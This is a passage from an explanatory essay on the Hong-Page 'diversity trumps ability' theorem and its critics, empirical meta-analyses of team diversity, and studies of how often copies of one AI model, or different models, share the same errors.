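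Every agent judges the points by the same values, so the agents share the same goal and differ only in how they search. They all recognize a better point as soon as one of them finds it, which rules out social conformity. A group can fail only by getting stuck at a shared blind spot, a point below the maximum from which no member's steps lead any higher.

### The theorem and its duplicates

The theorem describes a more abstract search. X is a finite set of solutions, V gives each solution a value between 0 and 1, and a single solution x* has the highest value. An agent is a function φ that takes any starting solution x to the solution φ(x) where the agent stops. The pool of agents, Φ, must meet these conditions:

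| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| No agent ever makes a solution worse | V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) for every x |
| An agent that has stopped cannot improve by starting again | φ(φ(x)) = φ(x) for every x |
| Difficulty: no agent finds the best solution from every start | For every φ in Φ there is an x with φ(x) ≠ x* |
| Diversity: from every solution except the best, some agent moves | For every x ≠ x* there is a φ in Φ with φ(x) ≠ x |
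| Uniqueness: one agent has the highest average score | Only one φ in Φ maximizes the sum of V(φ(x))ν(x), where ν(x) > 0 is the probability of starting at x |

As in the simulation, a group stops only where all its members would stop. An organizer forms the groups by drawing agents at random from the pool, with replacement. Each agent φ has a positive probability μ(φ) of being chosen on each draw. The theorem states that, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N larger than N₁, such that N₁ randomly drawn agents outperform the best N₁ agents from a separate draw of N.

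The proof first shows that a large enough random group will almost certainly have no sticking point except x*. From any other solution, at least one agent can move, and each draw produces that agent with probability at least m, the smallest of the drawing probabilities. The chance that n draws all miss that agent is at most (1 − m)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Since X is finite, the chance that the group lacks such an agent for at least one solution also shrinks towards zero.

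The rest of the proof shows that the group of top performers remains imperfect. In a large draw, the best agent, φ*, makes up a share of the agents close to μ(φ*), so if N is large enough there are more than N₁ copies of φ*. These copies fill the top group. They all get stuck at the same points, so together they do no better than a single φ*, which sometimes fails by the difficulty condition.

Thompson uses a die to illustrate how Hong and Page's proof makes the top performers identical. Each throw picks one of six agents. Fifty throws give a random group that almost certainly includes all six. Ten thousand throws give about 1,667 copies of the best agent, so the best fifty are all the same agent. Hong and Page acknowledged that the top performers are identical in their proof, but called this an artefact of the simplified version with finitely many solutions. They wrote that in a more general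 version, the top performers are similar but not necessarily the same.

Romaniega's *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives an example with three agents and four solutions that meets all the conditions. The table shows the value that each agent or group reaches from each starting point.

| Value at the start | Agent 1, or any number of copies | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agents 2 and 3 | All three |
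|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 1 |

Agent 1 is the best individual, but a thousand copies of it would still average 0.75. Romaniega writes that a random group without agent 1 could not outperform it in this example. This is wrong, because agents 2 and 3 together average 0.81.

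### What mathematics and computation can settle

Thompson showed that the theorem was false as published. Its diversity condition requires only that when one agent is stuck, another can move to a different solution, but Hong and Page had read it as meaning that another can always find a better one. If two solutions have equal values, agents may move back and forth between them forever without getting closer to the best one. Requiring that no two solutions have the same value repairs the theorem.

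Page replied in 2015. According to Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, the reply shows that the error Thompson found is easy to work around. Romaniega finds the replies on this point unsatisfactory, but also uses the repaired version of the theorem. Thompson was therefore right about the error, but the theorem could be repaired.

Romaniega found another false statement. Hong and Page had claimed that there must be a unique best agent if all starting points are equally likely and no two solutions have the same value. Suppose four solutions are worth 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 1. One agent can move only from the third solution to the best, and another can move only from the two lowest to the third. Both agents average 0.625, and together they always find the best solution, so no random group could outperform a top group that included both.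 Exact ties like this should be rare, but the example shows how much the theorem depends on one agent having the highest average, since even a tiny lead fills the top group with copies of that agent.

Hong and Page presented the theorem as the logic behind their simulation, but Thompson showed that the simulation does not meet the theorem's conditions. The simulated agents look at most 20 steps ahead on a ring of 2,000 points, so they can leave the point with the second-highest value only if the highest point lies within those 20 steps. This happens in about one ring in a hundred. In the other rings, every agent gets stuck at the second-highest point, and the diversity condition fails. The simulation also ranks 1,320 or 6,840 agents, with no duplicates.

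The theorem therefore cannot prove that the simulation's result will recur, but the result is easy to reproduce. Grim and colleagues, who treat the simulation as the main evidence, ran it on 1,000 random rings with groups of nine. The random group outscored the group of best individual performers on 97.6 per cent of the rings, with an average score of 94.82 against 92.53.

The distinction also matters for Hong and Page's opening example. An employer has tested 1,000 applicants and can hire either the 20 with the highest scores or 20 at random, and Hong and Page promise conditions under which the random 20 are better. Romaniega objects that the theorem does not make this comparison, because its top group consists of copies of one applicant. If the employer could not hire duplicates, the top group might include everyone the random group needs, and the theorem could fail. Romaniega is right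 about the theorem, but the simulation does compare the ten best agents with ten random ones. Page told a European Central Bank conference that diverse groups of 10 or 20 almost always win, which is accurate for random rings.

Thompson also denied that diversity explains the simulation's results. She built groups with the greatest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure, and all of them did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She credited the random groups' success to randomness, which improves many algorithms.

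The fault lies in the measure, the share of positions in which two lists differ. The lists (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) are completely different by this measure, although the two agents check the same points and get stuck in the same places. Grim and colleagues instead assembled groups non-randomly to cover as many step sizes as possible, and these groups significantly outperformed random ones. Daniel Singer, one of the co-authors, also defended the diversity explanation in a separate 2019 paper. These results favour variety of method over randomness as the explanation, though not variety as Hong and Page had measured it.

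### Triviality, duplicates and the meaning of the words

Page wrote in 2007 that the claim was true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true". Thompson called the corrected theorem trivial, and Romaniega compared Page's confidence to announcing that if p and q are true, then p and q are true. Nobody disputes the logic, since the conditions guarantee that the whole pool working together always succeeds and that the best agent alone sometimes fails.

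All theorems follow from their assumptions, so calling this one trivial is a judgement about how much it adds to its assumptions. The critics have the better case. The proof uses probability theory only to ensure that the random group contains the agents it needs and that the top group consists entirely of copies of φ*. The interesting claim is that the best problem solvers tend to think alike, and in the theorem this follows from drawing duplicate agents, whereas in the simulation the similarity of the best agents is a finding.

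The assumption that duplicates add nothing suits a fixed program better than it suits people. Thompson notes that ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, while ten people are unlikely to. Romaniega adds that under the theorem's assumptions a million Einsteins would do no better than one, although real ones could divide the work or continue where another had stopped. Copies of an AI model fall somewhere between fixed programs and people, because their instructions and information can differ.

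Thompson thought the problem itself was contrived, because an agent that could check every point would always find the highest. This objection is weaker, since people usually cannot examine every possible solution to a hard problem. She also pointed out that Hong and Page could have called the same formula a measure of "hostility" and concluded that hostility trumps ability. That is a fair warning against drawing lessons from a label, but a list of steps resembles a method of search more than it resembles hostility.

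Grim and colleagues credit Kuehn's 2017 defence with showing that Thompson's other criticisms do little damage to political theorists' use of the result. That is plausible for theorists who say only that diversity can outweigh ability, but others have made much stronger claims, including that groups of non-experts generally solve problems better than experts.

### Problems on which skill carries over

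The best agents on a random ring are mostly lucky. On the first ring that Grim and colleagues examined, all nine top lists contained steps of 4 and 12, but neither appeared in any top list on the next two rings. An agent's success on one random ring doesn't predict how it will do on another. Expertise is different, because someone who can judge the fuel efficiency of this year's cars should also do well with next year's.

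To model problems of this kind, the researchers made the ring smoother. They set random values only at scattered points, on average x points apart, and joined them with straight lines, so that neighbouring solutions had similar values. Some agents then did well on many different rings. Almost all the best lists included a step of 1, which is ideal for climbing a slope, and on smoother rings they also included a step of 12, which has the best chance of crossing a valley.

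With steps up to 12, random groups of nine scored higher than groups of the best problem solvers when x was below 4, and lower when it was above 4. The margin was small; when x was 6, the groups of the best problem solvers scored about half a per cent higher.

Skill that carries over helps the best performers but does not guarantee that they will win. Random groups regained the lead when agents could take longer steps. On rings with an x of 8, this happened once the longest possible step reached 24. As a rough rule, random groups did better when the longest step was at least three times x. Grim and colleagues suggest that a wider range of steps leaves more for a group of similar agents to miss. Random agents also had the advantage in larger groups, while the best performers had it in smaller ones.

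These findings are hard to apply, as the philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson explains in *Comments on "Expertise versus Diversity across Epistemic Landscapes"*, because an organizer would need to know how smooth a problem is and how many methods exist for solving it. Mayo-Wilson compares this to choosing explorers in the eighteenth century for an unmapped region. The organizer would want varied specialists if the country is rugged and the best mapmakers if it is gentle, but will learn which it is only after the explorers have left.

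Other researchers doubt that the model represents ability well enough to compare it with diversity. *The Diversity-Ability Trade-Off in Scientific Problem Solving* (2022) objects that the model oversimplifies problem-solving, and offers another in which ability plays a more meaningful part. Hong and Page's typical run supports this objection. The best agent scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so choosing diverse agents over the best ones sacrifices little ability, and even a modest gain from diversity can outweigh the loss. A related replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when.

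### Landemore's case for democracy

The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2013) used Hong and Page's results to argue that a deliberating assembly often gains more from cognitive diversity than from the competence of its members. She concluded that if the assembly has to be small, its members should be chosen by lot. She called the argument "purely a priori" and based it on an idealized form of democracy. A later version, which Romaniega quotes, adds that nobody can foresee which problems a country will face, so including everyone on equal terms is a sensible way to prepare for them.

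Romaniega objects most strongly to Landemore's remark that a random group of people who think differently is better than "a bunch of Einsteins". Landemore presented this as a surprising discovery, but the theorem assumes it by treating the Einsteins as copies of one person who sometimes fails. Romaniega also complains that Landemore's accounts of the theorem leave out the conditions that produce this result.

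The theorem's other conditions fit politics badly too. Everyone must rank the solutions the same way, and nobody may make a solution worse. Under these conditions, a large enough random group always reaches the right answer unanimously. Parliaments do not behave like this, so Romaniega concludes that the theorem does not apply to them.

Many assemblies also vote on only two options, and *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* shows that no pool of agents can then satisfy the theorem's conditions. The diversity condition requires some agent to move from the worse option, and the only other option is the better one. That agent therefore finds the best solution from either starting point, which the difficulty condition forbids. An assembly could avoid this problem by developing several proposals before it votes, unless someone else has already limited it to two options.

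Romaniega also argues that the theorem, properly applied, would support a form of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, because it requires every member to be competent. That conclusion is no more secure than Landemore's, because the theorem cannot show which citizens are competent. Romaniega proves a rival theorem in which "ability trumps diversity". It assumes that the diverse group has slightly less ability and that its members can block one another. Romaniega does not claim that this theorem applies to society, but it shows how much the assumptions determine whether ability or diversity wins.

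Landemore's point about uncertainty does not depend on Hong and Page's theorem. An assembly that cannot foresee its problems has reason to want members with many different methods, although a lottery may not be the best way to find them. But *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* (Benson, 2021) finds that diversity alone cannot show that democratic deliberation is better than every alternative. More recently, Landemore and Sakai's *Revisiting Plato's Cave* describes the diversity theorem as "more controversial" than Condorcet's.

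### What the result supports about real groups

The best group does not always consist of the best individuals. This is most likely to matter when the top performers use similar methods, the problem takes several steps, and members can recognize an improvement that someone else has found. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, calls the underlying mechanism "baton-passing", in which people build on one another's solutions. Barrett accepts that the theorem does not literally apply in realistic cases, but argues that baton-passing can still occur, even when people bargain from different values.

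People do not build on each other's solutions as smoothly as the agents do. In these models, as Mayo-Wilson points out, adding a member can never make a group do worse, whereas it can make a real committee do worse. The agents also accept every improvement immediately, which members of the hidden-profile groups often failed to do. Even people with the same evidence may disagree about which solution is better, a possibility that *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* (2025) says models of this kind leave out.

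Groups that covered the most step sizes did better than random ones, so the result does not justify hiring at random either. An employer who knows which methods her staff use should look for someone with a method they lack, which a random draw may not supply. The simulation draws from every possible list of steps, but Mayo-Wilson notes that people with similar education and training probably approach problems in similar ways. A hospital that drew eight names from a pool of electrical engineers, for example, would still have nobody who thought about flooding.

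Hong and Page limited their claim to differences in how people represent and solve problems. They thought it plausible that race, gender, age and geography influence those differences, but they warned that groups with varied identities often have more conflict and less trust. Studies of real teams are needed to show whether demographic diversity brings enough cognitive diversity to outweigh these drawbacks, because neither their simulation nor their theorem can.

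## What studies of diverse teams found, 2007 to 2026

Hong and Page's agents never distrust one another, but members of real teams may. Researchers have therefore worked from two opposed predictions about diversity. One is that diverse teams have more knowledge and overlook less, because members with different backgrounds know different things. The other is that members of diverse teams divide into "us" and "them", cooperate less and have more conflict. This second prediction comes from social identity theory, which holds that people favour members of their own group.

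The categorization-elaboration model, proposed in 2004, combines the two. It holds that a diverse team benefits from its wider knowledge only if members exchange and discuss what they know, and that division between them can prevent this. Reinert, Buengeler and colleagues reviewed 172 studies in *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects* (2025) and found that researchers often cited the model without measuring the two processes as it requires. Experimenters set the level of diversity themselves in only 18 per cent of the studies.

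In *It's about the process, not the product*, a meta-analysis of 406 effects, Traylor, Dinh and colleagues (2024) found that demographically diverse teams showed more signs of dividing into social groups. They found no support for a link between demographic diversity and how thoroughly teams worked through their information.

### Small averages in the early meta-analyses

Most meta-analyses test only whether more diverse teams perform better. In 2007 Horwitz and Horwitz combined 35 studies and found a correlation of 0.1 between performance and differences related to the team's task, such as members' functions or education. They found no reliable link between performance and demographic differences. In 2011 Bell and colleagues found that performance had small positive correlations with differences in functional background and small negative ones with differences in gender and ethnicity. The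 negative correlations appeared in studies of working teams but not in laboratory studies.

Van Dijk and colleagues combined 146 studies in 2012 and found average correlations with team performance of 0.05 for job-related diversity and −0.02 for demographic diversity. The correlations were statistically significant only when someone had rated the team's performance, not when researchers had used objective measures. Raters may have marked diverse teams down because they expected them to do badly, but there were also fewer objective results to analyze. In 2021, Triana and colleagues found that differences in personality, values and culture had no link with performance (−0.01), but teams with more of these differences reported more conflict (0.14).

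### The 2024 registered report

*The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) is the largest meta-analysis so far. It was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before data collection began, so the researchers could not quietly change their methods to suit the results. They searched in 13 languages and found 615 reports with 2,638 usable correlations. They included working teams of about three to 25 people and left out most studies of students.

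The last column below, calculated from their averages, gives the chance that a team with above-median diversity also performs above the median, assuming diversity and performance both follow a bell curve. With no correlation, the chance would be 50 per cent.

| Type of diversity | Correlations | Average | Range of the middle 80% of true correlations | Chance of above-median performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
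| All types | 2,638 | 0.024 | −0.17 to 0.22 | 50.8% |
| Demographic | 1,105 | 0.014 | −0.18 to 0.21 | 50.4% |
| Cognitive | 747 | 0.020 | −0.17 to 0.21 | 50.6% |
| Job-related | 786 | 0.042 | −0.15 to 0.23 | 51.3% |

All four averages are statistically significant, mostly because of the amount of data. The overall average accounts for about 0.06 per cent of the variation in performance, a share found by squaring the correlation. The researchers had decided in advance that a correlation below 0.1, or 1 per cent of the variation, would be too small to matter, and all four averages were reliably below that threshold.

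The overall range of effects runs from a 45 to a 57 per cent chance that a more diverse team performs above the median, so diversity probably helps in some settings and does harm in others. For example, one study associated ethnic diversity in the workforce of US federal agencies with better performance, and another associated it with worse. None of the factors Wallrich and colleagues had planned to test explained as much as 5 per cent of this variation. They could not test whether the effect depends on members feeling safe to speak up, because too few studies had reported it.

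Diversity was somewhat more useful where a team needed ideas. The average correlation was 0.058 for research and development teams, against 0.020 for other teams, and 0.056 for creative and innovative results, against 0.020 for other results. Cognitive and job-related diversity were also more positively linked to performance when tasks were complex, but demographic diversity was not. We would expect this pattern if the benefit comes from knowledge, though even the higher correlations are well below 0.1.

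The team used two methods to check for publication bias, the tendency of journals and authors to publish some results and not others, and found no sign that a preference for significant results had inflated the averages. But the reports contained only about a third as many significant negative correlations for demographic diversity as the team's model predicted. Some therefore seem to be missing, and the true average for demographic diversity may be even lower than 0.014. Articles that set out to test whether diversity affects performance also reported stronger correlations than articles that recorded diversity for some other reason, so someone who reads only the studies about diversity will get too favourable an impression of it.

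### Degrees as a measure of thinking

The figure of 0.020 for cognitive diversity provides little evidence about shared blind spots, though it seems to be the most relevant figure. Of the correlations in this category, 32 per cent concerned members' level of education and 28 per cent the subject of their degrees. Most of the rest concerned values, personality or intelligence.

By the first of these measures, the hospital committee would be cognitively diverse if some of its eight electrical engineers had doctorates and others had only a first degree, even though they would all share the same blind spot. Degree subject is a better measure, since it would at least distinguish a hydrologist from the engineers, but it would miss the difference between two engineers with the same degree who had learned to approach problems differently. It also usually counts all differences equally, so replacing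 an electrical engineer with a mechanical engineer would add as much measured diversity as replacing one with a hydrologist. When a measure captures only part of what researchers want to study, the correlation they find will usually be weaker than the real one.

The measures of performance are also only loosely related to error correction. Top management teams supplied 43 per cent of the data, and researchers often judged them by their company's financial results. These depend on interest rates, competitors and thousands of other employees as well as on whether the executives catch one another's mistakes. The average correlation for financial results was only 0.011.

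### McKinsey's figures on executives and profit

Far larger benefits appear in a series of reports by the consultancy McKinsey. Its 2015 report ranked large companies in the United States and Canada by the racial and ethnic diversity of their executives. In the most diverse quarter, 61 per cent of companies had profit margins above what was typical for their industry, compared with 41 per cent in the least diverse quarter. Vivian Hunt, a co-author of the reports, said that diversity was "driving real business results".

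Green and Hand (2024), in *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited*, tried to check McKinsey's results. McKinsey would not give them its data or the names of the companies, so they applied its method to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Like McKinsey's researchers, they judged each executive's race or ethnicity from a photograph and a name, for 6,931 executives in all. Of the companies in the most diverse quarter, 54.0 per cent had above-median margins for their industry, compared with 51.2 per cent in the least diverse quarter. They also tested other measures of performance, including sales growth and shareholder returns. Of 40 tests, 37 showed no significant relation, one was positive and two were negative.

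This does not quite refute McKinsey's figures. With about 125 companies in each quarter, a gap of 2.8 percentage points is compatible with anything from a 10-point disadvantage for diverse companies to a 15-point advantage. McKinsey's estimate was even less certain. If each of its quarters had 47 companies, as Green and Hand assume, its 20-point gap is compatible with a true gap of anywhere from almost zero to 40 points. A small benefit would fit both results, but McKinsey's was never strong evidence of a large benefit, because the true gap could easily have been close to zero.

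The timing is a more serious problem. McKinsey compared diversity in 2014 with profits from 2010 to 2013, so the executives it counted could not have caused all of the profits. Successful companies may have had more time and money to spend on diversity. Green and Hand kept the same order in their replication so that the results would be comparable. Their later study with Sekou Bermiss, described in Chicago Booth's *Do Diverse Leadership Teams Produce Better Performance?*, used diversity in each of five years to predict performance in the following year. Fewer than 5 per cent of its 270 tests gave a significant result, about as many as chance would produce. However, one year may be too short for a change of executives to affect profits.

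McKinsey told Chicago Booth that it stood by its findings and had always been clear that they showed correlation, not causation. That seems to conflict with Hunt's statement.

### The collective intelligence factor

Other researchers have studied whether some groups are generally more capable than others, whatever the task. In 2010 Anita Woolley and four colleagues gave groups tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor, which Woolley's team called collective intelligence, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in their scores. This factor correlated only weakly with the members' average IQ (0.15), but in the first of the team's two studies it strongly predicted how the groups did on a further, more complex task (0.52).

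Groups scored higher when members took more equal turns speaking, when they were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and when more of them were women. The last result concerns the proportion of women rather than gender diversity, though people sometimes cite it as a benefit of diversity. If scores always rose with the proportion of women, the best groups would be all-female and have no gender diversity. The researchers attributed the effect mainly to women's higher average scores on the emotion-reading test.

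Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-analysed data from six samples and concluded that a general factor explained little of the variation across group tasks. Woolley, Kim and Malone replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018). Rowe, Hattie and Hester then reviewed 19 samples in *g versus c* (2021) and found that Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every attempt by independent researchers had partly or completely failed.

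The independent researchers had mostly used fewer tasks and groups, which may explain some of the failures. Across all the studies with suitable data, the factor correlated at 0.26 with performance on other tasks, about half the original figure. Members' average IQ correlated at only 0.06 with performance in these studies, but Rowe and colleagues point out that earlier meta-analyses had put the correlation at 0.28. The higher figure is more than ten times the average that Wallrich's team found for diversity. Choosing able members therefore seems a safer way to improve a team than choosing members who differ on the usual measures, although this does not settle Hong and Page's claim about differences in method.

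Woolley's group responded with a larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How the members worked together predicted this factor best, followed by their individual skill and then the group's composition. But as Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams*, all 22 studies came from Woolley's group. The analysis left out the independent studies that had caused the dispute. In their own experiment with 29 groups of students, Rowe, Hattie and Munro found two factors instead of one and could not confirm the three predictors from 2010. Their sample was large enough to detect an effect as strong as the original but could easily have missed a weaker one.

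The two sides have since moved closer together. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed data from 22 studies with the same total number of groups and found a hierarchy of three components (memory, attention and reasoning). Another review, which Rowe, Hattie and Munro cite, found a single factor only for well-structured tasks such as logical puzzles, and several factors for tasks that involve planning, conflict or mixed motives. Deciding whether to launch a space shuttle is much closer to the second kind of task, so a group's score on puzzles may be a poor guide to how it would make such a decision.

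### Mock juries and trading markets

When experimenters choose a group's composition, its success cannot have caused its diversity. In 2006 the psychologist Samuel Sommers compared racially mixed mock juries with juries that were not mixed. *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles* (Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues, 2014) reports that the mixed juries deliberated longer, considered a wider range of perspectives and made fewer inaccurate statements. In a later experiment by Sommers and two colleagues, students read the background material more thoroughly when they expected to discuss it in a racially mixed group. Nobody had spoken yet, so the improvement could not have come from the other members' knowledge. Both experiments measured how carefully people prepared or deliberated, but not whether they reached the right decision.

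Levine and colleagues recruited 180 people in Southeast Asia and North America, many of them trained in business or finance, and randomly assigned them to 30 markets of six traders each. In 16 of the markets all six traders belonged to the area's largest ethnic group, and in the other 14 at least one did not. The traders saw one another in a waiting room, then went to separate cubicles and traded shares anonymously by computer for real money. Everyone had the information needed to calculate what the shares were worth, so the researchers had a right answer to compare the results with.

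Before trading began, each person privately answered questions about the prices at which they would buy or sell. People in the two kinds of market did equally well. Once traders could see one another's offers, prices became more accurate than these private answers in the mixed markets and less accurate in the homogeneous ones. Overall, prices fitted the true values 58 per cent better in the mixed markets. Traders in homogeneous markets were more likely to accept offers far above the true value, and their markets crashed more severely. Their errors also seemed to be more closely correlated, but this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068).

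Cognitive diversity is an unlikely explanation, because the traders had the same information and the minority members did not need to contribute anything new. Levine's team thought that people trusted the judgement of others from their own ethnic group too readily and copied their mistakes. If so, the errors in homogeneous markets came from social conformity rather than a shared blind spot, since the traders in those markets had judged prices better alone. Evan Apfelbaum, one of the researchers, said in *Ethnic diversity reduces risk of market bubbles* (2014) that the study spoke "more to the perils of homogeneity than the virtues of diversity".

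The finance professor Varma (2014), in *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles*, criticized the design because it included no all-minority markets. The minority traders might have been better at the task, especially if only the most talented members of a minority go into finance. The traders' private answers before trading partly address this concern, since they showed no difference in skill between the two kinds of market. But answering hypothetical questions is different from trading for money, and an all-minority market would have tested the point directly.

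Such small experiments also have a poor replication record. In *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?*, Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues repeated four well-known trading studies with 166 new markets. Only three of 14 significant results replicated, and the new effects averaged 2.9 per cent of the original size. The claim in Eckel and Füllbrunn's *Thar SHE Blows?* (2015) that markets with more women have smaller bubbles did not replicate. The replications did not cover ethnic diversity, so they are not direct evidence against Levine's result, but they are a good reason to repeat that study before relying on its figure of 58 per cent.

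### No human team consists of copies

The small correlations in these studies describe how results changed across the range of teams that researchers observed. Even the least diverse teams in Wallrich's data consisted of different people, with different memories, habits and careers, so the correlations do not show that a team could do without variety. In the same way, a study of adults who all eat between 2,000 and 2,500 calories a day could find almost no link between calorie intake and survival, but it would not show that people can live without food.

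To see how much shared errors could matter, suppose that teams of five engineers average their estimates of how high a flood would reach, and that each engineer's estimate is typically off by 20 cm.

| Team | Error correlation | Typical error of the team's average |
|---|---|---|
| More diverse people | 0.2 | 12.0 cm |
| Less diverse people | 0.3 | 13.3 cm |
| Members whose errors always coincide | 1 | 20.0 cm |

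A researcher comparing the first two teams would have to detect a 1.3 cm difference among everything else that affects their work, and might well report a correlation close to zero. Members whose errors always coincided would gain nothing from working as a group. The correlations of 0.2 and 0.3 are invented, but the point holds whenever ordinary teams differ much less from one another than from a team with no variety.

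Wallrich and colleagues argue that the lack of substantial correlations is still informative, because strong causal effects should have produced them. That is reasonable for ordinary teams, but they also think it highly implausible that each additional bit of diversity has the same effect. Only 33 of the 534 reports in English tested for a relation that wasn't a straight line, and only one of those properly tested whether the benefits of diversity eventually turn into harm. The index that researchers use most often to measure diversity already rises most when a uniform team gains its first different member. Replacing one man with a woman in a team of ten men raises the index from 0 to 0.18, while going from four women to five raises it only from 0.48 to 0.50. None of the reports discussed whether this weighting was appropriate.

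An average close to zero may also result from two larger effects that cancel out. If diverse teams gain from their wider knowledge and lose about as much through division, a group of identical members would have neither the gain nor the loss. It might perform better or worse than an ordinary team, depending on the task.

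## Whether copies of one AI model make the same errors

Copies of one AI model can give different answers to the same question. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. One different pick may lead two copies to reason their way to different conclusions. Different instructions or information can also lead them to different answers.

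How much copies of one model differ depends on the task. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models predicted individual voters' choices five times, and Claude gave the same answer every time for more than 99 per cent of voters. Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, vary more. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that an agent completed 24 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 12 of them on every attempt.

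### Slips and systematic errors

Slips are errors that vary from run to run, while systematic errors recur in every run. Suppose a hospital asks nine copies of a model how much fuel a generator burning 40 litres an hour needs for 72 hours, and how high floodwater could rise at the site. The model learned the flood level from an outdated report.

| Question | Right answer | Answers from nine copies | Majority answer |
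|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel, in litres | 2,880 | 2,880 (six copies), 2,808, 2,840, 3,880 | 2,880 |
| Flood level, in metres | 1.9 | 1.2 (all nine copies) | 1.2 |

A vote removes the slips that individual copies make in the fuel calculation, but not the flood error, which they all make. The hospital might even trust the wrong answer more because it was unanimous. Giving one copy a recent flood map might help correct the error, but adding ninety more copies would not.

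Many errors fall between these extremes. Voting on them makes the right answer more likely if most copies would give it, and less likely if most would give the same wrong one, as with the judges who faced misleading cases. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found both effects when two small models answered 198 hard science problems. Voting raised overall accuracy by three or four percentage points but lowered it on 57 per cent of the problems for one model and 66 per cent for the other.

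Better methods than majority vote for choosing among the copies' answers also have limits, because they can't select a right answer that no copy gave. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) collected 16 answers per question from each of three models. When the majority was wrong, at least one of the 16 answers was right in only 43 per cent of cases.

Agreement among copies is an unreliable sign that they are right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed sets of 50 answers that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025, gave to graduate-level science questions. When at least 80 per cent of the answers in a set agreed, the majority was still wrong 48 per cent of the time. For a smaller version of the model told to reason step by step, the figure was 28 per cent. Current models usually reason before they answer, so 48 per cent probably overstates the problem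 for them.

The most direct measurement of how far copies share their errors comes from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), which collected 2.5 million rough numerical estimates from 15 small models. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, which makes thirty copies equivalent to about 1.1 independent judges. Averaging thirty copies typically reduced the error by 1.7 per cent. If the copies had been as likely to guess too high as too low on each question, averaging would have reduced the error by at least 74 per cent.

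Making the copies' answers more random changed the group's error by about 1 per cent at most. Giving each copy different working instructions seemed to help, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

### Errors shared by different models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On the Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since even models with little else in common can choose the same wrong option when it looks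 plausible.

The 60 per cent figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while the error correlation ρ measures how strongly they tend to be wrong on the same questions. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about ten questions, and ρ will be close to 0. They could still choose the same wrong answer on six of those ten, or 60 per cent. If they instead failed on the same 100 questions, ρ would be 1 even if they never chose the same wrong answer. When several reviewers look for flaws, it matters most whether they all fail on the same cases. In a vote among several options, it also matters whether the voters choose the same wrong answer, because scattered wrong votes rarely win.

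Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different developers. On Helm, agreement rose by about two percentage points when two models shared a developer, and by more than five when one model's accuracy rose by one standard deviation. One possible reason is that accurate models fail mainly on the hardest or worst-written questions, which may mislead them all in the same way. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) used a measure that adjusts for accuracy and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A hospital that buys models from the best three suppliers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

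Two studies from 2026 measured ρ for models from large developers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts by the older GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini.

| Answers compared | Task | Average error correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the same small model | Numerical estimates | 0.91 | Fortuna and Bertalanič |
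| Two from different small models | Numerical estimates | 0.59 | Fortuna and Bertalanič |
| Two models from one developer | Mixed test questions | 0.53 | Chen |
| Two models from different developers | Mixed test questions | 0.46 | Chen |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | Forecasts | 0.77 | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* |

The studies use different tasks and scoring, so correlations can be safely compared only within a study. Using models from different developers lowered the correlation only slightly in Chen's data, and on a harder test it made almost no difference (0.40 against 0.38). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but these come from earlier research. By the formula for effective judges, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones, while three with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2.

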